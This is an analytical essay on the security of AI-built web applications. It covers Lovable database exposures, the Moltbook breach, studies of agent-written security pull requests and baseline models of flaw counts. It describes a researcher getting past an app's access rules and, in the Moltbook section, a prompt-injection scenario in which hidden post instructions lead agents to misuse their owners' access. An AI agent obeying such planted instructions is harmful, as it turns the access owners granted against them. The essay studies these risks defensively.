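The true rate of exposure among Lovable applications that store data is probably higher. The script checked only homepages, without logging in, and the 1,645 projects presumably include some with no database. Palmer also assumed that showcase projects were more polished than most. However, some of the readable tables may have held information that the owner meant to publish.

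In April 2025, Lovable added a security scan, but it only checked whether a table had any access rule, and such a rule can still let everyone in. Palmer went back to Linkable in May. By then the site charged a fee, and a Lovable employee maintained it. He deleted the part of his request that identified him as a user, which got him past the new rules, and added a record marked "paid" without paying.

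Palmer's technical notice, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), treats all of this as one vulnerability in Lovable, so at least 170 exposed applications share a single CVE record. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) marks that record as disputed in *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their application. A customer who chose Lovable because she can't program is unlikely to know that the access rules exist, even if her contract makes her responsible for protecting the data.

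### How other scans chose their applications

Escape, a company that sells security scanners, ran a much larger search. Its *Methodology* describes 5,600 public applications, about 4,000 of them from Lovable. Escape found them through launch directories, Reddit posts and Shodan, a search engine for devices and services on the internet. It reported more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets such as API keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers.

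These totals don't show what share of the applications were insecure. If each flawed application had one vulnerability, about 36% would be affected, but if each had ten, fewer than 4% would. Escape calls its results a lower bound because it avoided any test that might damage a live site and left out sites that looked health-related or educational. It also acknowledges that its sources over-represent applications that people promote.

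In *I Scanned 100 Vibe-Coded Apps for Security. I Found 318 Vulnerabilities*, Andrei, a solo developer who sells a scanning tool, scanned 100 public GitHub projects built with Lovable, Bolt.new, Cursor and v0.dev. He reported that 65% had security issues and 58% had at least one critical vulnerability. These figures contradict his finding that 70% lacked protection against forged requests, because he rates that flaw as critical, so at least 70% should have had a critical vulnerability. The 65% is the share that scored below 70 out of 100 on his own scale. Some of the projects may also never have gone online.

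Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) covers over 20,000 applications that an Invicti researcher generated himself. He found that security was improving overall, though several weaknesses remained very common. These applications can show what kind of code the models tend to produce, but not which applications people choose to publish or what data they put in them.

Palmer, Escape and Andrei don't describe scanning any hand-built applications. A comparison would be fairly easy to set up, because many Lovable applications store their data with Supabase, a database host that human developers also use, so the same script could test hand-built sites. It isn't obvious whether those sites would do better. Supabase turns on row-level security for tables created by clicking through its dashboard, but a person or an AI that creates tables with SQL commands has to turn it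 on separately.

That experiment would help only with applications that replaced a developer's work.

### What happened at Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents are supposed to write the posts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* names its creator as Matt Schlicht, who wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. He said he had a vision for the technical architecture and AI did the rest.

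At the end of January 2026, researchers from Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors. Within minutes, they found the address and public key of its Supabase database in code that the site sends to every browser, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. The key would have been harmless if the database had rules about who could read what, but it had none. When the researchers queried the database for a few agents, they received the agents' names and the secret tokens that controlled their accounts.

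Anyone could access about 4.75 million records, including 1.5 million of these tokens, some 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In a few of the conversations, agents had shared keys to OpenAI accounts. The researchers could also change any post on the site, and edited one to prove it.

Wiz traced the whole problem to a single database setting, but repairing the database took several attempts. Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the first fix, less than two hours later, closed three tables. The researchers then found that they could still edit posts, and later found another open table with 29,631 email addresses from people who had signed up for early access to a future product. The last fix came at 01:00.

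The risk fell mostly on people who had trusted the site with their details. The headline figure of 1.5 million keys, also reported by Fortune (2026), overstates how many people were affected, because only about 17,000 people owned all those agents. The keys opened only Moltbook accounts, which would not have existed without the site. A stolen token is therefore a real loss to its owner, but a small one compared with never having joined.

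The email addresses and OpenAI keys are different because they can be used elsewhere. A thief could send convincing scam messages to the addresses or run up charges on a key owner's account. The agents were also a danger because they read each other's posts. An attacker could have hidden instructions in a popular post, and any agent that followed them might have misused the access its owner had given it.

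Wiz describes what an attacker could have done and reports no theft by criminals. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, so it was evidently not hard to find.

Nobody can say whether Schlicht would have built Moltbook without AI. He might have hired a developer, who might have made the same mistake. Wiz compares the oversight to a leak it had earlier found at DeepSeek, an AI company with its own engineers. If Schlicht would have dropped the idea without AI, the whole exposure counts as risk added by AI.

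### What the builders would have done instead

Suppose the coordinator of a food bank asks an AI for an app where 300 volunteers can sign up for shifts. The app stores their names, phone numbers and home addresses. Like Moltbook, it has no row-level security, so anyone who looks for the list can download it.

If she would otherwise have kept phoning people from a paper list, the app has created a new danger. A burglar would have had to visit the office to steal the list, but the app exposes the volunteers to anyone in the world who scans for open databases.

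The answer is less clear when the app is compared with a spreadsheet. She might have emailed the spreadsheet to a dozen shift leaders, who would each have kept a copy after leaving the food bank, or shared it through a link that anyone could open. The app avoids those leftover copies but makes the list easier for strangers to find. With its one missing rule in place, the app would probably be safer than the spreadsheet.

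She could also have subscribed to a commercial scheduling service. Such a service usually has engineers who look after its security, and they probably wouldn't leave the volunteer list open to everyone, so her app is most likely less secure than the service would have been. But a single mistake in a shared service can expose all its customers at once. Services that build applications have this problem too. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports a later and much longer exposure.

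If she would otherwise have hired a freelancer, the app replaces code the freelancer would have written. It might be more secure, since freelancers often left passwords unprotected when nobody mentioned security.

The number of exposed sites that AI added depends heavily on what would have been built without it. In Lovable's showcase, 170 of 1,645 projects (10.3%) exposed their databases. Suppose that freelancers would otherwise have built a quarter of the 1,645, about 411, and that the rest would not exist. If freelancers exposed databases at the same rate, about 42 exposed sites would have existed anyway, and AI would have added 128. AI would have added none only if freelancers had exposed 41% of their sites.

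The quarter is invented, and the scans can't supply a real figure because they cover only the applications, not the people who made them. The best clue comes from Red Access, an Israeli security company that was looking for employees' unauthorised use of AI. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the company found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. Axios describes employees with no engineering or security training who publish internal tools, often without their company's oversight.

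Employees who used AI to build applications for their teams probably didn't have the budget for a freelancer. For many of them, the realistic alternative was to do without or to use a spreadsheet on the company's internal drive, which would have been private by default. Some of the AI tools made every new application public unless the user changed a setting, so an employee could accidentally publish something she meant only for her team.

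Still, Red Access was searching for unauthorised use, so its findings offer little evidence about shop owners, charities or start-up founders. Researchers could ask builders what they used before the app, what they would have done without the AI, and whether they had ever asked a developer for a quote. The last question would help because people may find it easy to say afterwards that they would have hired someone.

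### Security fixes by coding agents

Additional code can also remove vulnerabilities. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, started with 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. They searched these for words such as "vulnerability", "injection" and "crash", then had an AI model check the matches, which left 675. By September 2025, the projects had merged 354 of the 675 (52.4%), closed 219 without merging them and left 102 open.

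To see whether the pull requests added weaknesses, the researchers ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change. It reported at least one new issue in 104 pull requests (15.4%). The table combines their separate figures for five agents.

| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new Semgrep issue |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

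Reviewers rejected changes with new issues slightly less often than changes without them (28% compared with 33%), though they did reject the worst one, which had 109 issues. Over a third of all the issues (306) were inefficient regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns that can take so long on certain inputs that an attacker can freeze a server by sending one. But 289 of these were in rejected pull requests from GitHub Copilot, so few reached a project. Merged changes more often had path traversal, which lets a visitor reach files outside the permitted folder, or cross-site scripting.

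Of the 354 merged pull requests, 303 added no issue that Semgrep could detect, and 51 did. These counts don't establish a clear gain, because the study does not test whether any of the pull requests fixed the problem it was meant to fix. A Semgrep warning also isn't always an exploitable flaw.

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched the same 33,596 pull requests and checked the matches by hand. They found 1,293 that concerned security, almost twice as many as the other study found. Of those that reviewers had decided on, 61.5% were merged, close to the other study's 61.8% when open pull requests are excluded.

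The largest group of the 1,293, with 554, added security features such as login systems instead of repairing anything. These features are new code and can have flaws of their own. Another 506 fixed vulnerabilities, and 113 updated third-party packages. Projects accepted about 233 of the vulnerability fixes, or 53.9% of those they decided on.

A subset of the same projects merged 79.2% of people's security-related pull requests. The gap may exist because the agents did worse work, reviewers were more suspicious of them, or their changes were larger. Size matters, since projects merged about 86% of the agents' security pull requests with short descriptions but only 53% of those with long ones. Those with short descriptions were merged as often as the agents' other pull requests with short descriptions.

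### Fixes that people might have made later

An AI-written fix lowers risk only for as long as the flaw would otherwise have remained in the software. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw in any month. If a person would have fixed it three months later, the AI's fix removes about a 3% chance of exploitation. If nobody would have fixed it during the software's remaining five years, the AI's fix removes about a 45% chance.

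Siddiq and colleagues have some indirect evidence on whether people would have written the same code without AI. They found that 81.2% of Copilot's security pull requests were linked to an existing issue, an entry in a project's public list of things to do. Somebody had already described those tasks, so a person might eventually have done them. Only 2.4% of OpenAI Codex's security pull requests were linked to an issue, which might suggest that Codex fixed problems nobody had noticed.

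Neither figure shows whether the code would have been written without AI. Developers give Copilot a task by assigning it an issue, and some may have written the issue only because Copilot was available. Developers usually give Codex instructions directly, and could have asked it to fix a problem they had known about for months but never listed as an issue. An issue that had been open for two years before an agent fixed it would be better evidence than a new one, because people were evidently in no hurry to fix it themselves.

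*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined vulnerabilities in software packages that were serious enough for GitHub to publish a security advisory. Many advisories link to the commit that fixed the flaw, and the researchers searched those commits for signs of AI, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. They dropped 29 advisories in which "Devin" was a person's first name rather than the coding agent.

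This left 469 advisories, 448 of them with a direct credit to an AI tool. All but 38 of the 469 were from 2026. They made up at most 1.1% of all reviewed advisories in any month until November 2025, and between 6.4% and 9.9% a month from July to September 2026. About half concerned high- or critical-severity flaws, a similar proportion to other advisories from the same months. Some projects drop co-author lines when they merge a change, so the real share may be higher. But a credit doesn't show how much the AI wrote, and some of the linked commits may be tests or related changes instead of the fix.

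Most of these flaws would probably have been fixed without AI, but later. Maintainers who are preparing a public notice know about the flaw and have a strong reason to fix it. The AI may have saved them hours or weeks, but the study can't show which, because it measures how long GitHub took to review each advisory, not how long the developers took to fix the flaw. A flaw that nobody would have found without AI would be an exception, but Segal and colleagues did not record who or what found each flaw.

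They also did not trace who introduced the flaws. If an agent wrote a vulnerable function in March and another agent repaired it in June, AI left the project's users exposed for three months and produced no net improvement. Counting only the repair or only the mistake would misrepresent AI's effect on the project's security.

GitHub's reviewers may be struggling with the volume of security advisories. They reviewed 10,492 advisories published in the first nine months of 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. For advisories that projects publish on GitHub themselves, the median wait for a review grew from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September. A review triggers automatic warnings to other projects that use the affected package. Until then, attackers can learn about the flaw from the published fix while many users have not heard of it. Segal and colleagues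 suggest that agents may add to the queue by making changes easier to submit, but they did not test this.

### Whether new software only adds targets

One view is that additional software can only make security worse, since the best a new program can do is add no flaws. The Lovable and Moltbook cases fit this view well, because the builders didn't know about a basic protection and their users had no way to check for it. An app can also keep its users' data online long after its maker has abandoned it.

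Wiz's researchers draw a different conclusion from the Moltbook case. They argue that the answer is "not to slow down vibe coding", because it lets people with good ideas build real products. They want AI tools to switch on row-level security by default and hosting services to check for exposed keys before an application goes live. Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits from having more new software to protect. Its proposal is still sensible, since changing one default could have prevented many of the leaks that Palmer found.

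The two sides partly disagree about what to count. The food bank's app may save its coordinator five hours a week, which is a good reason to build it but doesn't make the volunteers' addresses any safer. The time saved therefore belongs in a judgement of whether the app is worthwhile, not in an estimate of net risk. A fair estimate of net risk does have to include replacing a spreadsheet that was open to anyone with the link, and fixing an old flaw, because both reduce the harm from insecure software.

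A new application's security risk is therefore entirely additional only if the alternative held no data that an attacker could reach. The opposing view also has a weakness, because nobody has shown how many of the hundreds of AI-written fixes worked, or how much sooner they came than a person's would have. The exposed databases are better documented, although it is often unclear how many people's data they held.

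Counting fixes and flaws would not decide between the two views, because one repair to a package that thousands of projects use may protect more people than a hundred leaking apps expose. Such repairs also rarely protect the people whom the apps expose. A volunteer whose home address is on the open internet, for example, gains nothing from a repair to software that the food bank has never used.

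## One workload counted against three baselines

Suppose an agency builds 100 small web applications a year, each with a login page. It then gives its developers an AI assistant, and they build 150 a year. In 100 of these, the assistant's code replaces code the developers would have written themselves. The other 50 are additional, so we need more than one baseline to work out how the total number of flaws has changed.

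### Splitting the change in two

Let *N*₀ be the number of programs without AI and *f*₀ the average number of flaws in each. With AI, there are *N*₁ programs with an average of *f*₁ flaws. The change in total flaws is *N*₁*f*₁ − *N*₀*f*₀, which is the same as

*N*₀(*f*₁ − *f*₀) + (*N*₁ − *N*₀)*f*₁.

The first term covers substituted code, and the second covers additional code, in which every flaw counts in full.

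The Gemini trial by Jost and colleagues provides realistic values for *f*₀ and *f*₁. Working applications averaged 3.19 of the five kinds of flaw without AI and 2.74 with paid Gemini. The table applies these averages to the agency.

| Applications | Compared with | Change in flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 substituted | Flawless expert code | +274 |
| 100 substituted | Typical code | −45 |
| 50 additional | No code | +137 |
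| All 150 | What the agency would have built without AI | +92 |

The first two rows describe the same 100 applications. They look much worse next to flawless code than next to the developers' own code, which would have had 319 flaws by the same standard. The last row is the sum of the second and third, and it is the only one that shows how much the AI changed the total number of flaws.

### How much output can grow before flaws do

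The total stays the same if *N*₁*f*₁ = *N*₀*f*₀, so output can grow by a factor of *f*₀/*f*₁ before the total rises. For paid Gemini this factor is 3.19/2.74, or about 1.16, so the agency could build 116 applications a year with roughly as many flaws as before. With free Gemini, which averaged 2.93 flaws, output could grow by only 9%.

In the trial itself, developers with paid Gemini built only 6% more working applications than developers without AI, and their working applications had about 137 flaws in total, compared with 150 for the group without AI. But each developer had just one application to build.

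Growth outside the trial may be much larger. Mawson (2026) reports in *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* that releases of AI-developed apps have doubled in a year. Some of those apps must have replaced ones people would have written by hand, so the total number of apps grew by less. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 77% rise in added lines of code for projects new to AI, but that figure does not measure how many more applications people build.

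The 16% is also imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the trial's published averages and standard deviations, runs from about zero to 36%. At the lower end, *f*₁ equals *f*₀ and AI makes the code no safer, so any growth adds flaws, and the agency's 50 extra applications would add about 160. Even at the upper end, growth of 50% would still add flaws.

The average hides large differences between the five kinds of flaw, as the next table shows.

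| Flaw | 100 applications without AI | 150 applications with paid Gemini | Break-even growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40 | 30 | 102% |
| SQL injection | 21 | 21 | 50% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79 | 99 | 20% |
| Poor checking of input | 83 | 117 | 6% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96 | 144 | 0% |
| Total | 319 | 411 | 16% |

The agency could double its output without adding to the number of badly stored passwords. But it should expect any increase in output to produce more applications open to forged requests, because paid Gemini made no difference to how often developers left out the defence against them.

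Fixing this one flaw would reverse the result. If the AI put the missing token into every application by default, the average would fall from 2.74 flaws per application to 1.78. The 150 applications would then have 267 flaws, 52 fewer than the original 100 applications had, and the break-even growth would rise to 79%.

All these figures assume that additional applications are as secure as substituted ones. That is plausible for an agency whose developers write both, but less plausible for people who can't program, because the trial tested only developers. If the additional applications averaged four flaws each, the total would rise by 155 instead of 92.

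### Applications with few users

An additional application may do less harm than a substituted one if few people use it or it holds little data. Multiplying the second term of the formula by a weight *w*, the exposure of an average additional application relative to a substituted one, allows for this. The change becomes −45 + 137*w*, which is zero when *w* is about 0.33. So if additional applications have a third of the exposure of substituted ones, the AI leaves the total roughly unchanged. If output doubled instead, the change would be zero at a weight of about 0.16.

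Such low weights are possible. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* describes a flood of apps that hardly anyone downloads, and an app without users has no customers' data to lose. But a single popular application can dominate the average. If 49 of the 50 additional applications had no users and the fiftieth had 20 times the usual exposure, the average weight would be 0.4, and the total would go up. Moltbook, which exposed some 35,000 email addresses, was one such popular application.

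### Why a count of flaws is not a count of harm

The expected harm from a flaw depends on how likely an attacker is to use it, how long it stays in the software and how much damage an attack would do. The figures so far leave out these factors, except for the rough weight for exposure.

Differences in severity alone could offset the agency's 92 extra flaws. With AI and 150 applications, there are about 10 fewer cases of insecure password storage, the same number of SQL injection flaws and 102 more flaws of the other three kinds. Expected harm would stay the same if one case of insecure password storage did about ten times as much harm as one of those 102 flaws. That is conceivable, because people reuse passwords, and a thief who can read them may get into customers' accounts elsewhere.

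Data on real attacks would help to set these weights. *Security* (2018) found that attackers exploited cross-site scripting far less often than the number of new flaws discovered each day suggested, though that evidence is old. MITRE (2026) has since examined the types of flaw behind 182 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Its usual list of the 25 most dangerous types reflects how common and severe reported flaws are, not which ones attackers prefer.

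Attackers use only a small share of known vulnerabilities. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* covers 237,687 CVE records and finds signs of exploitation for about 6%. Exploitation reached more than one organisation in ten for fewer than 5% of those, or at most about 0.3% of all records. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a similar overall share of vulnerabilities exploited, 5%. The list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, covered only 0.5% of CVE records in December 2024, partly because it is limited to products that matter to the government or to critical infrastructure. Mell and Spring warn that such lists may be incomplete.

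The share of vulnerabilities that are exploited appears to be falling. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of vulnerabilities newly listed as exploited with the number of CVE records published in the same period. The ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In those last six months, CVE records rose by 45% and exploited vulnerabilities by 10%. Garrity, whose company sells this kind of data, adds that evidence of an attack often appears months or years later, so the ratio for recent flaws may still rise. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the same two counts, does not divide one by the other, partly because more organisations may now assign CVE numbers. That would increase the number of records even if software got no worse.

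The contrast is sharper at Microsoft. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counts 5,552 flaws that Microsoft published from January to November 2026, up from 1,178 in the same months of 2025. The number that Microsoft marked as exploited fell from 23 to 21.

The agency's extra flaws can still do harm. Much of the recent rise in CVE records probably comes from better searching. Finding an old flaw in Excel raises the number of known flaws without adding any to Excel, and Excel is safer once Microsoft repairs it. But the agency's 50 additional applications contain flaws that did not exist before, and perhaps only attackers will ever look for them.

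Multiplying 92 by 5% to predict four or five attacks would also be wrong, because the 5% describes published vulnerabilities, mostly in products with many users, and flaws in small private websites rarely get a CVE number. Attackers have less reason to study one shop's login page than a product that thousands of companies use. But Palmer used a script to check 1,645 Lovable projects for the same mistake, and a criminal could do that too. Nobody seems to have measured how often attackers exploit flaws in small custom applications.

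### Repair times and shared mistakes

A flaw also does more harm the longer it stays. According to Mell and Spring, companies repair about 16% of their vulnerabilities a month. If every flaw has that chance of repair each month, it lasts about six months on average. An abandoned application may stay online with the same flaws for five years, roughly ten times as long. If additional applications had a third of the exposure of other applications at any one time, but their flaws lasted ten times as long, each flaw would do about three times as much harm.

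How much a quick repair helps depends on when attacks start. Garrity found a median of 80 days between the publication of a vulnerability and the first known attack, but for 23% of the exploited vulnerabilities, attacks had begun by the day of publication. Pogorelec (2026) reports a much faster pace in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, using data from the security company Rapid7. The two may differ because they count different attacks. Rapid7 (2026) listed about 40 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2026, while Garrity listed 495 in six months. Attackers also keep using old flaws. Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts targeted vulnerabilities more than ten years old.

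The odds of an attack would also be higher if the agency's 150 applications all came from one insecure template. In Garrity's data, a third of the vulnerabilities newly listed as exploited in early 2026 were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins, which put the same code on many sites. But the agency could also fix a shared template once and send the fix to every customer whose site it still maintains.

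People who defend computer systems already weigh flaws in this way. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, advise companies to prioritize flaws by the likelihood of an attack, the exposure of the system and the possible damage. A CISA directive recommends fixing flaws within as little as three days if they meet criteria such as known exploitation, high impact or exposure to the public internet. Studies of AI-generated code could report the same details about the flaws they find, which would make their totals much more useful.

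### Which baseline fits which decision

Suppose a bank could have its own security engineers write a new login system, but gives the job to ordinary developers with an AI assistant instead. The AI-assisted code should be compared with what the engineers would have written. If the engineers would leave an average of 0.5 (an invented figure) of the five flaws, the AI-assisted version, at 2.74, would have 2.24 more. The AI-assisted version beats a freelancer's, but that is irrelevant because the bank would not have hired a freelancer.

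For a team deciding whether to adopt an assistant, the starting point is the typical baseline, preferably measured on the team's own past code. The team also needs to decide what to do with the time it saves. If the agency kept building 100 applications a year, it would have 45 fewer flaws than before and about a third of its working time left over, some of which it could spend on reviews. If it built 50 more applications, it would have 92 more flaws than before. The same tool can lower or raise the total number of flaws, depending on how the team uses the saved time.

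The no-code baseline matters most when a company decides whether to offer an application builder to the public, since many customers would otherwise have built nothing. The company should estimate how many applications would not otherwise exist, what data those applications will hold and who will repair them. The trial's figure of 2.74 is of little use here because it comes from paid developers whom the researchers had asked to write secure code.

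Even before AI, nearly every new program added some risk, so a positive total alone doesn't justify keeping a builder off the market. The company also has to consider how useful the applications are, and that the people whose data they expose may have had no say. For deciding whether to make the builder's settings safe by default, the best comparison is between versions of the company's own product with and without those defaults.

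### Whether the typical baseline excuses poor work

One objection to the typical baseline is that it sets a very low standard. The freelancers in the trial left an average of more than three of five well-known flaws in each application. A company could sell an AI that leaves 2.74 and truthfully advertise it as safer than a human developer, though hardly any of the resulting websites would be fit to hold customers' data. If developers became more careless, the AI would look even better, though the code it wrote would be no safer.

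The objection to the expert baseline is that it assumes labour nobody would have hired. The task in the Gemini trial took an average of 144 minutes, so the developers earned about $25 an hour. A shop owner with a similar budget was probably not going to hire a security engineer. Counting all 274 flaws in the substituted applications against the AI would blame it for failing to match a person who was never going to do the work. It could also lead the owner to reject the AI and hire a freelancer who leaves 319 flaws.

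The reply is right about what AI has changed, but that doesn't show that 2.74 flaws is good enough. Some precautions that used to require an expert are now cheap with AI. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, adding one sentence that asked for secure code nearly doubled one model's score, and a default token against forged requests would more than offset the agency's extra flaws. A company can't justify leaving out such a precaution by pointing to what freelancers do, because its customers could have had the safer version for almost the same price.
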